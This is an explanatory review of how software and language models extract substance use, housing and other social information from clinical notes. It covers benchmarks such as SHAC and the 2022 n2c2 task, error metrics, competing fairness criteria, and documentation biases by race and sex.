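# Fairness and bias in extracting substance use, living status and other social information from clinical records

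## What is extracted from clinical notes, and what counts as an error

Social determinants of health are the social conditions and behaviours that affect a person's health. In clinical records, the common ones are substance use, employment, money and living status, meaning where and with whom a patient lives, including homelessness. Clinicians mostly record them in sentences, often under the heading "Social History". Extraction means using software to turn those sentences into structured fields, such as "current drug use: yes", that a computer can search and count. Fairness concerns whether the software's mistakes affect some groups of patients more than others, and what harm they cause. What counts as a mistake depends on what the builders designed the software to produce and on who decided the right answer.

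### Why the information sits in free text

Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Augment Structured Social Determinants of Health Data* that structured fields for substance use often allow only yes or no, while a note may give the amount, frequency and history of use.

American hospitals have a structured alternative to notes. Since October 2015 they have been able to record social circumstances such as homelessness or unemployment with diagnosis codes called Z codes (Z55 to Z65), but they seldom do. *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts, 2025) covered more than 7 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, who were hospitalized in 2022. Only 2.1% had a Z code on their first admission. The rate was 19.2% for mental health or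 disability admissions and 0.7% for surgery, a difference that has more to do with hospital habits than with which patients are poor. *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes* found a similarly low rate in children, 1.9% of 59,867 outpatients.

Doctors often know about a patient's social circumstances but leave out the code for them. *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims* (Enich, Tiderington and Cantor, 2025) examined New Jersey insurance claims and found that fewer than one in ten hospital claims for chronically homeless people carried the Z code for homelessness. One physician told the researchers, "I just don't stick the Z code in there," though the same physician's notes did record that patients were homeless.

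Hospitals want the missing information to refer patients to housing or addiction services, and since January 2024 they have had to report how many patients they screen for some social needs. Researchers want it to predict readmissions or suicide attempts. Public health bodies want to know how many people are homeless, a number that in the United States still depends on a count made on a single January night.

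At Nantes University Hospital in France, a language model found at least one social fact in the notes of 95.8% of patients, while diagnosis codes recorded one for only 2.8%, according to *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*. In Washington State, Lybarger and colleagues ran an extractor over 430,406 notes from 2021 and compared the output with the structured fields. Of the 11,567 patients whom either source marked as homeless, 32% appeared only in the notes, 64% only in the structured fields, and 4% in both. Many patients had no social history text, but even among those who did, the two sources agreed on only 5%. Some of the patients found only in the notes must have been identified correctly and others through extraction errors, but the counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

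### One passage, step by step

An invented social history might read: "Lives with fiancé. Drinks socially. Denies drugs, used cocaine in his 20s." The labelling rules used here come from the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), a collection of hand-labelled notes that is the field's main shared benchmark. *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020) treats each social fact as an "event" made up of a trigger (the words that signal it) and arguments (the details).

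The software first has to find the mentions. "Lives" triggers a living status event and "Drinks" an alcohol event. The last sentence contains two drug events, one for "drugs" and one for "cocaine". The passage doesn't mention tobacco or work, so the software should output nothing for them. If a database later lists this man as a non-smoker, missing information has been wrongly recorded as a denial.

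Each event then needs a status. For substances, the choices are none, current and past. The drinking is labeled "current", the drug denial "none", and the cocaine use "past". A human reader easily reconciles the two drug statements. The extractor that Lybarger and colleagues built in 2020 could hold only one event of each type per sentence. When a sentence mentioned current marijuana use and former cocaine use, it marked both as past. About 6% of the SHAC sentences with any event have more than one of the same type.

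Living status also needs a type: alone, with family, with others or homeless. A patient who lives with a fiancé is hard to label because the four types do not specify whether an engaged partner counts as family. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026) reports that a language model and SHAC's human annotators disagreed on this question.

Finally, someone must decide how to combine each patient's notes into a single field. In the Washington study, Lybarger and colleagues counted a patient as positive for the year if any note was positive, regardless of later notes. This rule is simple, but false positives accumulate as the number of notes grows. Suppose software wrongly reports drug use in 2% of the notes of people who do not use drugs. If the errors were independent, a patient with ten notes would have about an 18% chance of a false label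 (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2% for a patient with one note. Real errors are less independent because clinicians carry old text forward, but people who see doctors often still have a higher risk of being mislabeled.

The definition of the field matters as much as the merging. If "drug use" means current use, the man in the example is a non-user. *Cross-institution text mining to uncover clinical associations* (Sushil, Butte and colleagues, 2023) grouped current and past use together, and under that definition he counts as a drug user because he used drugs in his twenties.

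### Counting the errors

The usual measures are all calculated from one small table, shown below with invented counts for 1,000 patients. Of these patients, 100 currently use drugs according to the reference standard, which is the set of answers researchers score a system against.

| | Current drug use | No current drug use |
|---|---|---|
| System marks drug use | 80 | 45 |
| System marks no drug use | 20 | 855 |

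Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the remainder, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the attribute whom the system marks anyway: 45 of 900, or 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of the system's positive labels that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. Papers in this field usually write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value, and they combine the two in a score called F1:

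F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the table is 0.71, and a perfect system scores 1. F1 does not count the 855 correct negatives, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from a published F1 score.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the attribute is. In SHAC's test notes, homelessness accounts for 26% of the living situations recorded in Seattle and 2% of those recorded in Boston. For a system with the sensitivity and false positive rate shown in the table, about 85% of "homeless" labels would be correct in Seattle, but only about 25% in Boston. The same arithmetic applies to two groups of patients within one hospital. This is one reason people disagree about which of these rates a fair system should equalise.

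Every accuracy figure depends on the reference standard, which in SHAC is a trained annotator's reading of the text. If a nurse types "homeless" into the wrong patient's chart and the software extracts it, the extraction therefore counts as correct.

A wrong "drug use" or "homeless" label matters more than most data errors. A mistaken potassium value will look odd beside the next day's test, but no routine test contradicts a social label, and the patient may not know it exists. A clinician who reads "drug use", perhaps because software misread a line about alcohol, may doubt the patient's account of pain. A patient whose homelessness is missed can be discharged with no referral and with medicines that need a refrigerator. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that mismeasured social risk can also misdirect resources and distort payments to hospitals. To test the effect on research, Sushil and colleagues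 measured how five social factors related to orders not to resuscitate or intubate a patient, once with manual labels and once with extracted ones. The two estimates differed substantially for employment, drug use and tobacco use. The study's extractors had F1 scores of only 0.57 to 0.65, so more accurate ones might distort the estimates less.

### SHAC and the 2022 shared task

The released version of SHAC holds 4,405 social history sections. Of these, 1,877 come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The other 2,528 come from emergency notes, progress notes and discharge summaries written between 2008 and 2019 at the University of Washington (UW) and Harborview medical centres in Seattle. Four medical students did the original labelling. On 300 notes that two of them labelled separately, they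 agreed almost perfectly about where the events were (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is full agreement). The corpus paper defines twelve event types, but systems generally extract the five common ones: alcohol, drugs, tobacco, employment and living status.

Homelessness and drug use are rare in randomly chosen notes, and a model learns little from few examples. Lybarger and colleagues therefore used a preliminary model to select 71% of the training sections, favouring varied sections about which the model was most uncertain, but chose the test sections at random. Current or past drug use appeared two and a half times as often in the model-selected sections as in random ones.

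In 2022 the National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2), a series of public competitions in clinical language processing, ran a shared task on SHAC with the University of Washington. Fifteen teams took part. According to *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023), a trigger counted as correct if it had the same event type as the annotator's trigger and overlapped it by at least one character. Status and type labels had to match the annotator's, and details such as "2 packs" had to match word for word.

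Microsoft's system came first in all three parts of the contest, but its lead over the runner-up was never statistically significant. It scored an F1 of 0.901 when trained and tested on Boston notes, 0.889 on Seattle notes when trained on notes from both cities, and 0.774 on Seattle notes when trained only on Boston notes. The drop in Seattle was partly because the organisers had chosen many of the Seattle notes in this part for their difficulty. On randomly chosen Seattle notes, the top teams' overall scores fell far less, but their scores for living status labels still fell by 0.17. Boston clinicians tended to write "homeless", while Seattle clinicians also wrote "undomiciled" or "living on street", or only named a shelter. The systems missed many patients described in these other ways. They also made the opposite error, extracting events from empty templates ("Tobacco use: _") where the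 clinician had recorded nothing.

The task overview also reports that the systems extracted risk factors less accurately than signs of a settled life. The extractor from the Washington study, which was trained on the same corpus, scored at least 0.94 on "none" for substances but between 0.59 and 0.81 on "past" use, and 0.91 on living with family but 0.80 on homelessness. Denials such as "Tobacco: denies" are short and nearly always look the same, while a drug history can be described in many ways. Notes with several events of one type were also harder, and these tend to belong to people with more severe social needs. The extracted data are therefore more accurate for patients with uncomplicated lives. These scores compare accuracy across labels, so a different kind of study is needed to tell whether race, sex or age makes a further difference.

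### From keyword rules to prompted models

*Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of social information in text, most of them on health records. Median F1 scores for the different types of model ranged from roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Few of the studies examined bias systematically.

The oldest method is a dictionary of terms with rules for negation and context. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on labelled notes, as most of the leading 2022 teams did. In prompting, the user gives a large language model written instructions, often with a few worked examples, without training it further.

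Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, compared a rule-based system with prompted language models on 226 short passages from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston. The 23 detailed categories covered topics such as housing, food and work, but not drug use. The rules found 159 facts correctly, missed 163 and raised 79 false alarms. OpenAI's o4-mini, with five examples in the prompt, found 283, missed 39 and raised 37 false alarms. The rules failed on "Section 8", a rent subsidy, because the term was not in their dictionary. The larger GPT-5 did no better than o4-mini. A strict prompt that demanded explicit evidence gave fewer false alarms, and a liberal one gave fewer misses, so whoever writes the prompt influences which kind of error affects patients more often. Sensitivity, the share of facts found, is probably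 overstated for every system, because Wang and colleagues used the rule system's own search patterns to pick the passages. Facts worded in ways that no pattern covered had little chance of entering the test.

Dogan and colleagues used SHAC to test models that reason step by step before answering. They gave each model the annotation guidelines and 50 labelled examples, ran every note three times, took a majority vote and cleaned up the output. The o4-mini model reached an F1 of 0.866 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.825. Neither model was fine-tuned, yet both scores come close to Microsoft's 0.889 from 2022. The comparison is loose because the 2026 scoring accepted partial overlaps where the contest had required exact matches. Both models did worst on drug events. The F1 for o4-mini was 0.904 on alcohol and 0.805 on drugs, and it missed about a quarter of the labelled drug information.

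The three then read 100 records by hand and found 78 scored errors. They attributed 23 to the answer key or the scoring, including the fiancé case. In 21 of the 55 real errors, the model reported one event and dropped others of the same type. The prompts printed with the paper may have contributed to the errors. They instruct the model that two events of one type cannot occur in the same sentence, which rules out the correct answer to "Denies drugs, used cocaine in his 20s". They also instruct it to treat a "last use" of a substance as current use, which could lead it to label someone who stopped years ago as a current user.

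Another seven errors were missed facts that the note implied but did not state. The model identified homelessness when the clinician wrote "homeless" but not when the clinician wrote "on the streets". The 2022 systems, trained on Boston notes, had also failed on nearly the same phrase, so the weakness has persisted despite a change in technology.

SHAC is also an easy test in that its sections average fewer than 40 words. A hospital admission can produce dozens of notes that mention a patient's housing or drug use in passing, sometimes inconsistently. Khan, Landes and colleagues (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models*, observe that language models label single sentences well but have more trouble with long records, where the relevant statements may be far apart.

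## How different groups can end up with different errors

Information about a patient's drug use or housing goes through several steps before it becomes a data field. A clinician has to ask about it, the patient has to answer truthfully, and someone has to write the answer down. Software then reads each note, and a rule combines the readings into one value per patient. Groups of patients can differ at every step, and in how annotators label their notes, but the usual accuracy scores only measure how well the software's output matches those labels.

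### From a patient's life to a data field

Clinicians choose which patients to ask about drug use. A doctor who asks a young man in the emergency department may not ask a retired teacher at a routine visit, so her notes would contain no answer for the software to extract.

Patients choose what to tell clinicians. A mother who fears that child protection services will find out has a strong reason to deny using drugs. Health literacy also affects what patients report. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a symptom score for children with bowel disease. Families with low health literacy may underreport symptoms, while better-informed families may overreport them to secure better care. Patients could probably underreport or overreport trouble with rent or food too.

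Clinicians decide what to write down. In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, for example, notes rarely documented exposure to toxic substances, especially for Black patients.

Annotators have to interpret what the clinician wrote. In *Assessing longitudinal housing status using Electronic Health Record data*, Chapman, Cordasco and colleagues (2023) report that experts who labelled veterans' notes for housing stability reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.7. If clinicians write more vaguely about one group, annotators have to guess more often for that group, and the software learns from their guesses.

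Some developers save money by letting a model produce the labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that semi-automated labels are especially likely to reinforce spurious biases. In medical imaging, *False Confidence* (2026) tested software that outlines the bones of the neck. None of 63 comparisons between patient groups showed a statistically significant gap when the software was scored against experts' outlines, but 11 did when the same predictions were scored against another model's outlines. The second model had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so the two models' outlines were closer to each other than to the truth. As a result, scores varied much less from patient to patient, and tiny gaps became statistically significant. A hospital that uses one language model to label notes and another to extract information from them runs a similar risk.

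Software can perform differently across groups even if its design makes no reference to race or sex. It may have been built from fewer examples of how clinicians write about some patients. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Using natural language processing to identify the status of homelessness*, applied a rule-based system built on notes from emergency and hospital patients at Kaiser Permanente Southern California to people with serious illnesses such as cancer. In a first check of 30 patients whom the system had marked as homeless or at risk, only 60% of the labels were correct. Clinicians described housing differently for these patients, and the team had to revise the phrase lists.

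The revised system also has a rule about gender. If a note contains "he is homeless" and the database lists the patient as female, the software ignores the statement, on the assumption that it refers to a relative. This probably prevents many false positives, but for a transgender man whose record still lists him as female, the rule would discard a true statement about his housing.

It is hard to predict which group a model will work less well for. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained models to recognise childhood obesity from earlier diagnoses and found that the models worked better for African American children and for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They attribute this to the most informative diagnoses being more common in these children's records.

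### Equal scores against the notes, unequal results for patients

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 people who use drugs. Clinicians record the drug use of 160 users in group A (80%) and 120 in group B (60%). The software finds 90% of the recorded users in both groups and produces no false positives, so it identifies 144 users in A and 108 in B.

Auditors who compare this output with the notes will calculate a sensitivity of 90% for each group, but sensitivity measured against patients' actual drug use is 72% in A and 54% in B. A researcher who counts the labels will conclude that drug use is a third more common in A, although the two groups use drugs at the same rate.

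Better software would not narrow the gap between A and B. The extractor missed 16 users in A and 12 in B, while another 40 and 80 were missed because their notes were incomplete. Perfect extraction would raise sensitivity to 80% in A and 60% in B, widening the gap from 18 points to 20.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out a general version of this problem for tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers score these tools against arrests, because nobody can observe all offences. Let f be the share of a group whom the records show as positive and the tool finds, m the share whom the records show as positive and the tool misses, and α the share who are truly positive but have no record of it. The true false negative rate then lies between two limits:

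m ÷ (m + f + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (m + α) ÷ (m + f + α)

For group B, f is 0.108, m is 0.012 and α is 0.08, which gives a range from 6% to 46%. The range is wide because a crime prediction tool might rate the uncaught offenders as high or low risk. But an extractor can rarely find something that nobody wrote down, so its true error rate will be at or near the upper limit, which is 46% for B and 28% for A.

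The formula assumes that records contain no false positives. Clinical notes do contain some, and these can also differ by group.

Auditors can't find this kind of gap by studying the notes more closely. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) argues that in medical prediction generally, when a label means different things in different groups, recognising the problem takes outside knowledge of how the data were collected. It cites an algorithm that used future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm's bias became apparent because Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores.

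### More notes, more chances of a false label

For housing, Xie and colleagues marked a patient as positive if any note was positive, the same rule that Lybarger and colleagues used in Washington State. If the false positive rate is 2% per note and errors are independent, a patient with 5 notes has a 10% chance of a false label, and a patient with 40 notes has a 55% chance.

A group with more chronic illness will have more notes per patient and therefore more false labels, even though the software is equally accurate on everyone's notes. Auditors who score one note at a time will find a 2% false positive rate in every group and miss this difference.

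Software is more likely to miss homelessness in patients with few notes. Suppose that each note about a homeless patient has a 30% chance of mentioning homelessness in words the software recognises. The chance of finding it at least once is then 30% with one note and 83% with five. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* explains that people with more medical encounters are more likely to receive various diagnoses, a pattern epidemiologists call "informed presence" bias. *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection* found that, in three health systems, the measured prevalence of three diseases rose as researchers required more visits for inclusion.

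The number of visits is also related to housing. In Chapman and colleagues' sample, veterans who had been unstably housed averaged 7.0 visits a month, compared with 5.1 for the others. At Kaiser, the system marked 0.4% of seriously ill patients with no emergency visits as homeless or at risk, and 10.7% of those with ten or more. Much of this difference must be real, since homelessness leads to emergency visits. But a rule that accepts any positive note would produce a difference in the same direction even if housing and visits were unrelated, and the study's overall accuracy figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

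The 55% figure is too high for most real patients, because clinicians copy text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all words were duplicates, and the share approached 60% in records with many notes. Software will usually label a copied sentence the same way as the original, so a copied note adds little new risk of error. If 20 of the 40 notes were pure copies, the chance of a false label would be 33% instead of 55%.

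Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copying can spread a mistake through a record until nobody can correct every copy. Copying can also repeat outdated information. A statement such as "staying in a shelter" may be true in March but reappear in notes long after the patient has found a flat.

Chapman and colleagues combined notes more strictly, counting a veteran as unstably housed on a given day only if at least half of that day's notes with a clear housing status recorded unstable housing. This filters out scattered errors, but not a false or outdated sentence that clinicians have copied into most of the notes.

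### Four definitions of fairness

Even if the notes were complete and every patient had the same number of them, people could still disagree about whether the software was fair. Suppose it has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate in each of two groups of 2,000 patients. In group A, 20% of patients use drugs, and in group B, 5% do.

In A, the software correctly marks 320 of the 400 users and wrongly marks 80 of the 1,600 non-users. In B, it correctly marks 80 of the 100 users and wrongly marks 95 of the 1,900 non-users. The label "drug use" is therefore correct for 80% of the marked patients in A but only 46% in B.

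Whether this is fair depends on which rate should be equal. The table gives the four most common criteria.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | 80% and 5% | 80% and 5% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 80% | 46% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients marked | 20% | 9% |

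Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the first two criteria as replacements for demographic parity. They objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate system, and that a system can satisfy it by choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. Both objections apply strongly to extraction. If homelessness really is more common in one group, a hospital could equalise the share of patients labelled homeless only by missing some homeless patients or wrongly labelling others.

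Predictive parity is harder to dismiss, because a clinician who reads a label wants to know how likely it is to be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it conflicts with equalized odds. If p is the prevalence in a group, the correct labels make up a share p × sensitivity of the group, and the false ones a share (1 − p) × false positive rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio between the two shares, which leads to:

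false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates have to differ. To raise PPV in group B to 80% while keeping sensitivity at 80%, the hospital would have to cut B's false positive rate to about 1.1%. Non-users in A would then be almost five times as likely as non-users in B to receive a false label. The hospital could not reach the same PPV in B with a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, because B would need an impossible sensitivity of 380%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states the general rule that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold when prevalence differs, but only if the false positive rates differ.

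Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

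Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three conditions: a score of 30% means a 30% chance in each group, the average score among people with the attribute is the same in each group, and so is the average among people without it. All three can hold only if the attribute is equally common in each group or prediction is perfect. The proof also applies to human judgement, so having a nurse assign the scores instead of software would not remove the conflict.

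The conflict is milder for extraction than for predicting crime, because the answer is often already in the text and software can read it almost perfectly. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, PPV would be 98% in A and 91% in B, a gap of 7 points instead of 34. If the notes are reliable, it is therefore better to start by improving accuracy than by arguing over the criteria.

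The difference in prevalence also needs checking before anyone uses it to excuse unequal error rates, because it may come from the records rather than from a real difference between the groups. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS assuming that white and black defendants reoffend equally often and that the police miss more of the white offenders. In most of their scenarios, the true disparities were larger than the measured ones.

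### Offers of help and labels that bring sanctions

The choice of fairness criterion should depend on what happens to a patient after the software flags them. Paulus and Kent distinguish predictions on which patients want a high score, such as those that give access to a scarce service, from predictions that lead to coercive measures, such as involuntary commitment or a child abuse investigation.

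If a hospital uses the label "homeless" to offer housing support, the main harm is to the homeless patients it misses, since a false positive only leads to a phone call from a social worker. Equal opportunity fits this use because it gives homeless patients in every group the same chance of an offer. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing bias, also recommends comparing missed cases when the intervention is meant to help people.

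This reasoning has to change when help is scarce. If a programme has 50 places and the hospital has 500 homeless patients, the programme will leave out at least 90% of them however good the software is. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) describes a small programme of this kind. False negative rates were close to 100% in every group, so the ratio of the groups' sensitivities was a more practical comparison. In such a programme, a false positive may also take a place from someone who needs it, so predictive value matters more.

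When a "drug use" label could lead a doctor to refuse pain medication or a hospital to call child protection services, evaluators should compare false positive rates across groups. Chouldechova considered a case where everyone with a positive label receives a harsher penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not have the attribute, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses prisons to explain how false positive rates differ from predictive parity. Predictive parity concerns the share of prisoners who are innocent, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are in prison. A patient who does not use drugs has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

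*Fairness in machine learning: against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and that they seemed important mainly because, in the COMPAS case, the group with the higher rate was also the disadvantaged one. A group with higher prevalence tends to have more borderline members, so even an unbiased predictor will make more false positive errors in that group.

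The argument is convincing for forecasts, where a false positive can be a reasonable prediction that turned out wrong, but it is weaker for extraction. If a doctor wrote down that a patient said she does not use drugs, and the software marked her as a user, the software misread a sentence. A group that suffers more of these misreadings has a legitimate complaint, however common drug use is in that group.

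Equal false positive rates are not enough to justify penalising someone. In the example with 2,000 patients per group, the rates are equal, yet 54% of the "drug use" labels in group B are wrong. A hospital should not penalise anyone because of such a label, so predictive value must also reach an acceptable minimum in each group. Developers can also achieve equality by making the system worse for the group it serves better, a problem known as "levelling down".

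The same field often serves both purposes. A "drug use" label that an addiction service uses to offer treatment is also visible to the doctor who prescribes painkillers. Auditors therefore need to compare both false positives and false negatives between groups, but few studies have done so. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies of racial bias and found that nine used only one measure of fairness. The most common measure overall was equal opportunity difference, which does not count false positives when the label is the outcome of interest.

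### Small subgroups

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside by assuming that they knew the true error rates, but auditors have to estimate those rates from a limited number of labelled patients. Sensitivity is calculated only from the patients who have the attribute. In a group of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 5%, that is 50 people. If the software finds 40 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

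Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in a group with 200 drug users and 70% in a second group with 50. An audit of this size has only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. An 80% chance would require about 290 drug users in each group. If 5% of patients in the second group use drugs, annotators would have to read the records of about 5,800 randomly chosen patients from that group alone.

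Real test sets are far smaller. Xie and colleagues checked their final system on 100 patients. It marked 64 of them as homeless or at risk, and four of those labels were wrong. In the full population, 18.7% of the patients it marked were Black and 4.2% were Asian and Pacific Islander. If the test set had the same mix, about 12 of its 64 marked patients were Black and about three were Asian and Pacific Islander. Four errors are too few to compare error rates between groups. Even if the software found all 12 homeless patients in a group, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

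Counting notes or visits instead of patients makes a small sample look larger than it is. Chapman and colleagues had 796 visits from periods of unstable housing, but these came from 12 people, whose visits resembled each other. For one of their data sources, a register of homeless services, the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 8% to 46%.

Auditors who divide patients more finely, for example into older Black women and younger Black women, have fewer patients in each group and more comparisons to make. If there are no real differences, about three of 63 comparisons will be significant at the 5% level by chance. *False Confidence* therefore recommends reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance. One of the significant age gaps in that study was 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and every group in that test scored above 97.

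*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a method that combines a small set of labelled records with a larger unlabelled set to estimate each group's error rates more precisely, without extra work for annotators. The estimates still depend on correct labels, so if clinicians record drug use less often in one group, a more precise comparison with the notes will not reveal that difference.

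## Studies of the records: who is asked, what is written down, and in what words

Researchers can look for differences between groups in the records themselves, before running any extraction software. Most of these studies count something simple, such as how often clinicians ask a question or how many notes contain the word "noncompliant". The counts are easy to misread because a difference may come from how often clinicians raise a subject, how they describe it, or whether what they write is true.

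### Mention, wording and truth

Suppose a man uses cocaine about once a month. One doctor writes "uses cocaine monthly", another writes "cocaine abuser", and a third never asks. The first two notes differ in tone, but an extractor should turn both into "drug use: current". The third doctor's note leaves the field empty. If a fourth doctor wrote that the man injects heroin, the note would be false even if its wording were respectful.

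Researchers measure frequency by counting how many patients in each group have any mention of a subject, and tone by comparing the words clinicians choose for the same fact. Accuracy is harder to measure because it requires a source outside the note, such as the patient's own account. Nearly all the large studies measure frequency, tone or a mixture of the two.

The tone of a note sometimes affects what software can extract from it. *Linking Electronic Health Records and In-Depth Interviews* (Hirsch, Durden and Silva, 2022) quotes a note explaining that a patient had no inhalers at home, partly because of the cost. Software could find a money problem in that note, but not in "noncompliant with inhalers", which another clinician might have written instead.

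Tone also depends on more than single words. In *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 physicians and described five ways of expressing negative feelings about a patient, including disapproval, discrediting and stereotyping, and six ways of expressing positive feelings, such as compliments. Researchers in larger studies mostly search for listed words, which is faster but misses much of this language.

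### Which patients clinicians ask

UNC Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, began adding social screening questions to its electronic records in late 2019. In *Evaluating Redundancy and Biases in EHR Social Determinants of Health Data Screening*, Powers, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 1.8 million adult patients up to the end of 2022. In those years, care teams generally had to ask each patient only one question a year. By the end of that period, they had asked 13.6% of patients how hard it was to pay for basics such as food and housing, and 9% about alcohol.

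Some clinics hardly screened at all, so the team compared patients only within sites that used a given question. The comparison covered 17 questions, none of them about alcohol, drugs or homelessness. With so many patients even trivial differences are statistically significant. Powers and colleagues therefore counted a difference only if it raised the odds of being asked by at least 25% or cut them by at least 20%. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

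By that standard, clinicians were less likely to ask men than women 13 of the questions, including those on stress, exercise, social contact and violence by a partner. They were also less likely to ask American Indian and Alaska Native patients than white patients the same 13 questions, and less likely to ask Asian patients than white patients 10 questions. They were more likely to ask Black patients than white patients the questions about money and transport, with no difference of that size on the other 15. No question showed a difference of that size between Hispanic patients and other patients in how often they were asked.

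The main tables give only the direction of each difference. For example, if 13.6% of one group were asked about money, a second group with 25% higher odds of being asked would have a rate of 16.4%. If 30% of people in both groups had trouble paying for basics and everyone asked answered truthfully, the records would show hardship for 4.1% of the first group and 4.9% of the second.

Powers and colleagues also compared patients who always declined a question with patients who always answered it. Between 0.6% and 11.1% of patients always declined, depending on the question. Hispanic patients were less likely to decline than non-Hispanic patients on 16 of the 17 questions, and American Indian and Alaska Native patients were less likely to decline than white patients on 14. Black and white patients did not differ. Asian patients declined more often on money, stress and most social questions, and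 less often on partner violence. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, missing answers at UNC therefore seem to result more from clinics not asking than from patients refusing. But patients who answer may not answer truthfully, and the data don't show why clinics asked some groups more often than others. Some of these differences, such as asking women more often about partner violence, may be deliberate.

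Ordinary notes also differ in the topics they cover. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* found that clinicians' sleep-related keywords could predict a child's race or ethnicity, most clearly between Black and white children. Software trained on such notes could use these recording habits as a shortcut. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, which covered 1.8 million critical care records, found that 48 of the 50 most frequent content words were the same for men and women, but that content varied more between ethnic groups.

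### Negative words and race

Two American studies published in 2022 found more negative wording in notes about Black patients. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) analysed 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at an academic medical centre in Chicago. They searched for 15 descriptors such as "aggressive", "refused" and "noncompliant", and trained a model to separate negative uses from positive ones ("has been compliant") and irrelevant ones ("non-adherent bandage"). About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. After adjustment for insurance, illness, setting and other factors, the odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). The odds ratio was 2.88 when the team left out patients with diagnoses of delirium, substance use or mental illness, so those conditions do not explain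 the difference.

Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, applied published lists of stigmatizing terms to 48,651 admission notes written at another academic centre in 2018. They counted 2.5% of the notes as stigmatizing, and the rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. Among patients with a substance use disorder, the overall rate was 3.4%, and the gap between Black and white patients was 2.16 points (0.77 to 3.55) after adjustment for the disorder's severity.

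Himmelstein and colleagues also checked the neutral alternatives to the stigmatizing terms and found no racial pattern in their use. This suggests a real difference in tone, because the neutral terms should also be more common in Black patients' notes if clinicians simply wrote more about drugs, diabetes and pain there. How often clinicians raised a subject probably plays some part too. The plain words "adherence" and "compliance" were more common in notes about Black patients, so clinicians may have written about following treatment more often.

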